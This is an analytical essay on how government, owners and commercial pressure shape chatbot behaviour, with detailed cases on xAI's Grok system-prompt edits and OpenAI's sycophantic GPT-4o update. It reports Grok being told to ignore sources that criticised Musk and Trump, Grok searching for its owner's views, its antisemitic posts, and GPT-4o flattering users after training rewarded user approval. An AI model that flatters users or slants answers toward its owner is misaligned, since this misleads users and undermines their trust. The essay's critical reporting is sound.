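Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change speech that the government could not lawfully regulate directly. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them it could recommend prosecution, and gave the lists to the police. Officers then visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unlawful system of informal censorship.

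The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told insurance executives that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize views and try to persuade companies to abandon them, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress those views. To tell persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's language and authority, whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the listener perceived a threat.

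Both cases involved pressure on intermediaries, as Hegseth's order to contractors did. Lin decided Anthropic's case mainly on retaliation grounds, but she cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business relationships cannot raise a free speech claim. Hegseth's conduct on February 24 also looks coercive under the *Vullo* standard, since he had power over the company, set a deadline and described the punishment. It is still contestable whether he was trying to suppress speech or to obtain a service.

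### The constitutional case against the "woke AI" rules

Trump's order on "woke AI" is harder to challenge than the measures against Anthropic, because it mostly tells agencies what to buy. An opponent could still object that it singles out DEI and so appears to disfavor one set of opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court said that the government may not try to correct what it considers bias in private speech. The opponent could argue that the order tries to do this through contracts.

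A second argument relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. A condition that makes a developer retrain its only model also controls what private users read. This objection is especially strong against restrictions on training data, because they govern how the company builds its general product. The order's vagueness makes the problem worse, since a cautious developer may remove more than the order requires.

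The government's best reply is that it is buying a tool for its own staff. When an agency uses a model to draft a letter, the letter is the government's speech, and the government may decide what its letters say. The order also leaves developers free to sell a different model to everyone else. The government could also cite *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court tolerated vaguer standards for spending than for punishment, but it warned that it might rule differently if officials used subsidies to suppress disfavored viewpoints.

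The reply is convincing for a model that only government employees use, but much weaker for a condition that forces a developer to change its public model. GSA's current clause mostly avoids that problem because its wording is softer. Challenging the rules as written would therefore probably be difficult, but a challenge to a particular use of them could be much stronger, for instance if an official suspended a vendor because its consumer chatbot had criticized the president.

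The Anthropic rulings would favor different sides in such a case. Lin's ruling would help a vendor that could show officials were angry about what it had said. The appeals ruling would help the government if it had first put its demand in a contract and the vendor had refused to sign. Officials who want to change a model's politics thus have a reason to write their demand as a purchasing term, even if their motives are the same.

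Neither ruling decided whether the Constitution protects a model's answers as its developer's speech, because both judges could rely on what Amodei and his company had said. A vendor challenging the "woke AI" rules would have more trouble avoiding the question, because those rules are about what the model says. The vendor could argue that writing a specification and training a model to follow it are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. The government could answer that no person chooses the words of any particular response.

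There might also be nobody to bring the case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to be responsible for their injuries. A ChatGPT or Claude user who suspected political pressure behind an amendment would face the same obstacle. Anthropic could sue because it had refused in public and the government had punished it in writing. A developer that quietly complies has little reason to sue, and its users may never learn enough to do so.

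### What the law leaves to the developer

The law is clearest about the means officials may use. They can criticize a behavior specification, argue for a different one and decline to buy the model, but they cannot threaten a company with government power to suppress its views or punish it for criticizing them. Courts still disagree about cases in between, particularly whether the government may exclude a supplier from all military work for refusing a contract term.

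None of this determines whether a developer should agree to a demand the government is entitled to make. The Pentagon could lawfully ask for "all lawful uses" and stop doing business with Anthropic if it refused. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the military move to another vendor.

There is a good argument for agreeing with the Pentagon. Elected officials and the people they appoint answer to voters and Congress for military decisions, while company executives do not. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, the military would have to plan around the moral views of dozens of firms, some much less scrupulous than Anthropic.

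But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because an agency usually makes the first judgment about whether its own plans are legal, and courts may never review a secret surveillance program. Even if every official obeyed the law, Amodei's worry that it had not caught up with AI surveillance would remain. A developer may also know about failures in its model that the customer has not seen, which is a good reason to withhold the model from tasks where mistakes can kill people.

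Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is easier to defend on these grounds than its objection to surveillance, because it depends on the company's knowledge of its own product. The surveillance objection requires a private company to act on its own view of what the law ought to forbid. That would be troubling if Anthropic could impose its view on the military, but the Pentagon had other suppliers and immediately signed with one of them, so the refusal mainly limited what Anthropic would take part in.

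The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it would not have helped Anthropic if the same demand had come from its investors or its largest private customer. A developer's owner can likewise order employees to change a system prompt for political reasons, and threaten to fire them if they refuse, without raising any constitutional question.

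## Changes to Grok's system prompt at its owner's demand

Elon Musk controls xAI, so he can get Grok's instructions changed without negotiating a contract or passing a law. He promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, but he has often complained publicly that its answers are too "woke". Those answers are often public, because users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a reply there.

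xAI edited Grok's political instructions repeatedly in 2025, and outsiders could sometimes see a complaint followed within days by an edit and a change in Grok's answers. Musk's role in the edits varied. In July, xAI rewrote the system prompt after Musk had publicly promised to fix Grok's answers. The company attributed two earlier edits, in February and May, to people acting without permission, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered either one.

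### The February instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that the reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction did not dictate an answer, but it made Grok disregard the evidence against Trump and Musk, who owned the company.

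Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025), and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved.

The wording and the reversal are well established, but the account of who made the change and why depends on Babuschkin's word. His account is plausible, because an employee who wants to please an owner may act without an order. That would make this a small case of anticipatory compliance inside a company. Even on xAI's account, one person could change what Grok told the public about xAI's owner and the US president without anyone else's approval.

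Users caught the edit because Grok would reveal its system prompt. In a since-deleted post that Willison preserved, Babuschkin defended this openness, writing that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

### The "white genocide" edit and xAI's promises

On May 14, 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions questions about HBO Max, Medicaid cuts and a baseball player's salary. In the baseball reply, Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had rejected it. The system prompt edit evidently made Grok raise the subject, but did not make it endorse the claim every time.

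More than a day later, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its policies and core values. The company did not name the person or publish the instruction. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the instruction's text, but Platformer warned that chatbots often invent such details, so the exact wording remains unconfirmed.

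No known complaint preceded this edit. Musk, who is from South Africa, often shares claims that white people there face violence and discrimination, and the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans that week. These facts explain why people suspected Musk, but they don't show that he knew about the edit. The subject came up even in a discussion of baseball salaries, which a careful propagandist would probably have avoided. This suggests that whoever made the edit worked fast and didn't test it.

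In the same month, Grok posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It is unclear whether the same edit caused the post.

The company made three promises in response:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, so that the public could review them
- to add checks that would stop employees from changing the prompt without review
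- to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock

xAI acknowledged that it already had a review process and that someone had got around it. The promises still matter, because they gave outsiders a public procedure against which to judge later edits.

### The July edits

The next edits followed a complaint in June, when an X user objected to Grok's statement that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Multiple studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

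On June 21 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements, which xAI would use for training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

Over that holiday weekend or on the Monday after it, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well. The May version had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI also told Grok that it didn't need to repeat the assumption about media bias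 to users, so those who never looked up the prompt would not have known about it.

Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* reproduces two answers from this period. A user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, and Grok replied that it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. When the same user asked about Republicans, Grok said electing more of them "isn't inherently bad", though it mentioned a risk of overreach. The answers clearly treat the two parties unequally, but they are only one pair, which a user chose to share.

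Musk's demand and the new text are on record, but nobody outside xAI knows whether he chose the words. He probably set the general direction of the changes, because he had promised a fix and the instruction about media bias closely matches his complaint about "legacy media", though Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it unclear whether he was driving them.

A second exchange shows the same sequence more clearly. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of Musk's causes. Even without the edited line, the timing and content of the change suggest that Musk was behind it.

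### The antisemitic posts and the 16-hour explanation

On July 8 Grok began posting antisemitic messages. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had described children killed in a Texas flood as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism", and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

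NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok seemed to stop posting text replies that afternoon. That night, Grok's account posted that xAI was removing the messages and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. He later blamed "a system prompt regression", PC Gamer reported. In an apology published overnight on July 11–12, xAI said that an update had activated old code, which the company no longer intended to use, in a system that feeds instructions to the bot. According to xAI, the code was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X, but the underlying language model was not at fault.

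xAI said it had looked for the cause by running ablations (removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers change) and had identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last called for engaging, humanlike replies. In xAI's view, the combination made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and imitate hateful posts in the same thread.

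Willison had initially blamed the incident on the published prompt's lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims. After xAI gave its account, he checked the history of its published prompts and found that the "politically correct" line xAI blamed had never been there. xAI was therefore attributing the incident to unpublished instructions, less than two months after it had promised to publish Grok's instructions.

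The two lines sound alike and are easy to confuse. The published one permits substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect", and the unpublished one encourages Grok to offend people. xAI blamed only the unpublished one. This suited the company, since the published one was closer to what Musk had been asking for. But the explanation makes some sense, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread full of trolls accounts for praise of Hitler better than an instruction to make well-supported claims does.

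The claim that the language model was not at fault is harder to accept. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. If a few lines were enough to push Grok there, xAI had probably not trained it well enough to resist them. Experts consulted by The American Prospect (2025) thought it almost certain that Musk was making Grok more right-wing through further training, changes to the system prompt, or both. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without access to the model, and xAI did not release the results of its ablations.

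xAI withdrew the published permission for politically incorrect claims but soon brought it back. The table shows the order of events, drawing on xAI's account, The Decoder's reporting and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

| Date in July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | xAI permits "politically incorrect" claims in the published prompt | Users accuse Grok of a shift to the right |
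| About 8 | Deprecated instructions take effect for 16 hours | Antisemitic posts |
| Soon after the posts | xAI removes the permission from Grok 3's prompt | Answers to political questions shift sharply left |
| 11 | xAI tells Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | Answers shift right again |
| 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that includes the permission | The permission is back in force three days after the apology |

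Despite the removal, the prompt for xAI's next model, Grok 4, which launched on July 9, still contained the permission, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) noted.

A revised prompt was somewhat more careful. It required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for politically incorrect claims, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI also told Grok to assume bias in posts by X users as well as in the media, and let it ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer. These changes are sensible, and the last could protect Grok from manipulation by either side. But xAI still allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims, which showed that it regarded the antisemitic posts as a technical failure and did not intend to give up the policy Musk wanted.

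### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within a day of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The visible record of its work showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. Other users found similar searches on abortion and immigration. Grok did no such search when asked about the best type of mango.

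AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok checked the polls, found that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the election, and then wrote that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok did not refer to Musk.

xAI had not put an instruction to consult Musk in the published prompt. Willison's best guess was that the model had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred from this whose opinion should count. The phrasing mattered too. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, they got a longer answer with arguments for and against.

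xAI largely confirmed this explanation. In a comment added to the prompt by July 13, it wrote that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Two days later, it explained that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) reproduced the new instruction, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

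xAI fixed a related problem the same way. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the web, where it found jokes about "MechaHitler". xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

In this case the pressure came from users and journalists, and the edit reduced the owner's influence. The case suggests that an owner can affect a model's politics without anyone changing the specification, because the model can find the owner's opinions. Someone comparing versions of the prompt before July 13 would have found nothing objectionable.

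### The New York Times experiment

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how much these edits had changed Grok's answers. Reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by accessing Grok through xAI's developer interface and adding system prompts that xAI had used on particular dates. They asked every version the same 41 political questions, taken from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that runs opinion surveys.

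By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData.

The reporters asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, it declined to choose "without neutral statistics", but under the July 6 prompt it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents. xAI had not mentioned violence in the new instructions, so a general permission to be politically incorrect was apparently enough to reverse the kind of answer Musk had complained about.

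Another question was about the number of genders. Grok answered "potentially infinite" on July 8, but by July 11 it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said that science recognizes two.

The shift to the left on social issues, which nobody at xAI is known to have wanted, shows the limits of this method. A system prompt does not change what the model learned in training. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" does not specify a position on abortion, so the model has to work one out from its own associations, and the editor may not expect the result. An editor could instead write a rule for every issue, but a long list of dictated opinions would be much harder to defend if anyone published it.

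The test has a real strength. If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, the prompt was the only thing that varied, and it is the likeliest cause of the differences. They also collected thousands of answers, so a few odd replies probably did not determine the result. It is therefore better evidence than a screenshot from X, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Missing conditions.** Grok's replies on X also depend on the thread, on web searches and on instructions that xAI may not have published. A reconstruction from the published prompts would leave out the very lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.
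- **Several edits at once.** xAI often changed more than one line between versions. The test can show that a new prompt moved the answers, but it can't show which sentence did so.
- **Direction without size or accuracy.** Counting the answers that moved right does not reveal how far they moved, or whether they became more accurate.

The number of questions is also small. Suppose 22 answers moved right, 14 moved left and five did not move. If each of the 36 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in four, so the overall tilt to the right is weak evidence by itself. The pattern by subject is more convincing, because random changes would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

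The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version that runs without the prompts written for X. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That is probably right, but the business version may still have had some guidance from xAI. By November 2025, xAI's published files included short instructions that it inserted before conversations with models on its developer interface, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

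### Musk's defense

Musk argues that the edits correct an existing bias. In a July 13, 2025 post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that the internet contains far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn’t write very much!" On this view, a model trained on that material would lean left before anyone at xAI wrote an instruction, so leaving the prompt alone would also be a political choice.

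Musk's view that AI models are biased has some support, since people from both parties saw a Democratic slant in nearly all the models in the Polarization Research Lab's survey. The neutral performance of "Unprompted Grok" does not refute him, because it was neutral in the sense that it resembled ChatGPT and Gemini, which Musk also considers biased.

An opinion piece in TechCentral replies that some answers sound left-wing only because they follow the evidence. A model that has learned from credible research will describe climate change as real and urgent, and a developer who "corrects" this makes the model less accurate. This argument is strong for climate change and vaccines. It is weaker for the piece's claim that diversity programs have measurable benefits, which is more contested, and it doesn't apply to questions that are mainly about values.

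Even if Grok started with a left-wing bias, Musk has to show that these edits corrected it. Some of them could have. The instruction to search for sources representing all parties applies to everyone, and a Democratic owner could have written it. The instruction to presume media bias is more doubtful, since it requires Grok to distrust a whole class of sources before reading them. February's instruction protected two named people from criticism, so it was not a correction.

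Grok's fertility answer was not neutral either. Asked about the greatest threat to Western civilization, Grok had first said "misinformation", which was contestable, and the new answer was also contestable and matched Musk's own view. A neutral model might have listed several threats and explained who worries about each.

Musk rejected a similar defense of Google's Gemini, which produced images of female popes and Black Nazis in February 2024. According to an opinion piece in NDTV, Google had adjusted the system so that a request for a picture of a lawyer, for example, would not always produce a white man. Google too was trying to correct a skew that its model had learned. DiResta recalls that Musk joined the attacks on Google and said he was glad it had overplayed its hand. Those attacks were reasonable, because users had not asked for the change and could not see the instruction. The same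 objection applies to instructions that xAI left out of its published prompts.

### Grok's prompts and politics by late 2026

The July edits did not end conservative complaints about Grok. In November, PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket when a user showed it a sample ballot from Virginia. Grok also advised voting for a redistricting proposal backed by California's Democratic governor.

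A year later, Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans when Convovo's researchers made it choose. But *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) reports that when the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates by name, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races. Grok's consumer app also refused the original question. The 2025 and 2026 results come from quite different conditions, so they don't show that xAI made another political edit in between. The most prominent change to Grok's rules in 2026, its restrictions on sexualized images, followed pressure from regulators rather than from Musk.

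Musk still has the power to demand such edits. By May 2026 SpaceX, which he also controls, had described Grok as one of its own products in a share filing that Willison excerpted.

xAI has only partly kept its promises of May 2025. It did publish prompts, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found files for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X and a feature that explains posts. This was more than several Chinese developers offered. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no system prompts for their leading models.

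But the published set was incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally revealed the instructions for its optional characters. xAI told one character to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the idea that a secret global cabal controls the world. A persona that users choose is less deceptive than a hidden slant in the ordinary chatbot, but people can't judge it properly if they haven't seen its instructions.

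xAI's promise of review is harder to assess, because the company has not explained who approved the July 2025 edits or how deprecated instructions reached the live bot. If reviewers approved the instruction allowing politically incorrect claims, review did not protect Grok from its owner's preferences. The promised monitoring team, if it existed by then, also failed to stop the antisemitic posts before they became a public scandal.

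Willison pointed out in July 2025 that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the published version could differ from the live one through carelessness or intent. He recommended updating the files automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Grok's prompt files were still public around the middle of 2026, according to the *grok-prompts* listing on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects. In July 2026 xAI also released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the main system prompt. Willison noted that xAI published the code as a single upload with no earlier history, so readers could see the current instructions but not how they had changed. The SourcePulse listing does not show when xAI last updated Grok's other prompts. Anyone who wants to know which instructions the public chatbot is following in late 2026 still has to extract the live prompt and compare it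 with the published one.

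## Pressure from users, revenue and competition

Commercial pressure usually can't be traced to one person, as the pressure on Grok can be traced to Musk's documented complaints. After training GPT-4o partly on what users liked, OpenAI released a version in April 2025 that flattered people, although no customer is known to have asked for one. Government agencies, whose contracts also bring in revenue, put their demands in writing, but consumers mostly click, subscribe and cancel. A developer has to interpret those signals, and in doing so it can change a model's behavior without changing the written rules.

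### How user approval made GPT-4o sycophantic

OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning, in which it scores a model's answers and trains the model toward the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The new signal, changes to memory and the use of fresher data had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

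A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the totals are:

honest answer = 0.8 + 0.5*w*

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9*w*

Training favors the flattering answer once *w*, the weight of approval, exceeds 0.5. Two changes that each add 0.3 to *w* would be harmless separately, but together they would bring it to 0.6, above that threshold. These numbers are invented, and the real system has many more signals.

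OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

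OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, then monitored usage and feedback for two days before it edited the system prompt and began restoring the older model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's April 29 admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI did not amend the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. Its remedies were mostly about training and testing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it planned to refine its training techniques and system prompts. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before deployment and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials went well.

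OpenAI's account does not mention revenue or competitors, but it is reasonable to infer a commercial motive, because a company that sells subscriptions needs people to like its product. The clicks also gave OpenAI information about what users wanted. OpenAI's mistake was to let them outweigh a written rule and the doubts of testers who knew that rule well. User feedback also helped reveal the problem after the launch, so the company had reason to keep listening to users but to rely less on their immediate reactions.

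### The rule against pursuing revenue

The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing goals that don't follow from the Spec or from legitimate instructions. The forbidden goals include revenue and upselling, whether for OpenAI or for other language model providers. This is a root rule, so it takes priority even over OpenAI's own system messages.

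In the section's example, a user on the free plan is thinking of upgrading but is short of money. The user needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved answer compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. OpenAI marks "You should definitely upgrade!" as a violation. The model may still recommend a paid plan when it clearly suits the user's goals and circumstances.

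The October 2025 version of the "No other objectives" section does not mention how long people spend using ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI said the section included a commitment to optimize answers for user benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Either the company had added this commitment in the meantime or it thought the section's general ban already covered time spent on ChatGPT.

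The later description is stronger because it covers OpenAI's intentions as well as the model's goals. The sycophantic GPT-4o flattered users because training had rewarded flattery; it did not need a goal of keeping them online. But "non-beneficial" is open to wide interpretation. A student who spends three hours learning calculus with ChatGPT probably benefits, while a lonely user who can't stop chatting may not. OpenAI would need something other than total time spent to tell them apart.

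### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026, that it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT within weeks. *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that chief executive Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and links his reversal to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended the ads as part of the strong business model that the company needs to bring AI to people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

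Competition had briefly delayed the plan. On December 2, 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI issued a "code red" directive to focus on improving ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that this postponed advertising and other revenue projects. A developer losing users to a rival may put quality ahead of new income, at least for a while, because ad revenue depends on having users.

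OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the first tests of ads in ChatGPT. Adults in the United States using the free tier or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, would see labeled ads below answers when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI would not place ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and said that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it put user trust ahead of revenue.

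OpenAI reconciles advertising with "No other objectives" by keeping ads separate from the model's answers. The answers are meant only to help the user, while another part of the product makes money from the page, which is consistent with the rule as written. OpenAI also commits in the Spec's red-line principles never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Secretly instructing the model to favor an advertiser would therefore break both that commitment and the "No other objectives" rule. Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged in the October 2026 version.

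The separation will be harder to maintain if OpenAI lets users ask questions through an ad before buying, as it has suggested it might, because someone has to instruct the model that replies. The Model Spec already lets business customers promote their own products. In one example, a store tells its shopping assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward its own goods. If OpenAI gave advertisers the same powers, the model could promote a product on the advertiser's instructions, and OpenAI would collect the fee without the model pursuing revenue for OpenAI. Users would then have to rely mainly on the ad's label for protection.

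Ads also give OpenAI a new reason to want people to stay longer. When a customer pays a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation adds to computing costs without bringing in more money, although heavy users may be more likely to renew. With ads, each further answer is another place to show one, so OpenAI's promise about time spent now matters more. The company made that promise before it had shown any ads, so it is evidence of OpenAI's intentions but not of how the company would behave once the ad income arrived.

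### The plan for erotic content

OpenAI publicly changed its policy on sexual content in response to demand, but then failed to deliver the change. According to TechYes, the company began exploring the idea after users and developers requested a "grown-up mode". In August 2025, though, Altman said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He was discussing short-term choices that would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goals.

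Two months later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, contrasted the announcement with the podcast. Critics soon objected. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could reliably keep children out and warned that nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be. Altman responded by defending the policy as a matter of freedom and comparing it to the age limits on R-rated films.

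Altman's August remarks show that he knew sexual products were commercially tempting, but his two statements don't prove that he changed his mind for money. An animated companion is a different product from written erotica, which OpenAI had been considering since May 2024.

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. When the company delayed it again, a spokesperson said other work was a higher priority for more users, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports. In late March, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely so that it could first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

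The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI's engineers found it difficult to safely reverse the models' training to avoid sexual content. When the engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The article also reports that some employees doubted that an erotic ChatGPT fitted the company's mission, and that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to its reputation.

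Age checks were another obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million of them could have passed as adults. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10%.

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had already unanimously opposed the feature, partly because users might form unhealthy attachments. The company carried on until the other objections accumulated. The Next Web suggests the investors' objection may have been decisive, which would mean that commercial pressure helped stop a change customers had requested. That is plausible, but the technical failures alone could have justified stopping. Investors' worries about reputation are also the kind of concern the Model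 Spec's "license to operate" goal covers.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not set a launch date for erotic content in ChatGPT, and its restrictions remained in place, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had announced a new policy on erotica without changing ChatGPT's behavior, almost the reverse of its GPT-4o update, which changed the behavior but not the policy.

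### Anthropic's acknowledgment of commercial pressure

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, which pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic concedes that this success also creates constraints and competitive pressures, and that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires. It adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

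Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value the company's profits for their own sake. It asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behavior could cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion.

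Anthropic's admission that it faces competitive pressure is believable because the company had little to gain from making it. But the admission is too general to show which rules Anthropic would have written differently without competitors, or whether any particular amendment was made for commercial reasons. It also doesn't prove that competition shaped the whole document, or that Anthropic resists the pressure it describes.

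### Is market demand a legitimate reason for an amendment?

Users know things about their needs that specification writers do not. A nurse may want frank information about overdoses, and a novelist may need a violent scene. If the model refuses, they can complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer learns that its rule was too strict. No single customer has much power over a large AI company, so user pressure also spreads influence among many people with different values. Without that pressure, a few employees would decide what everyone else may read. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police".

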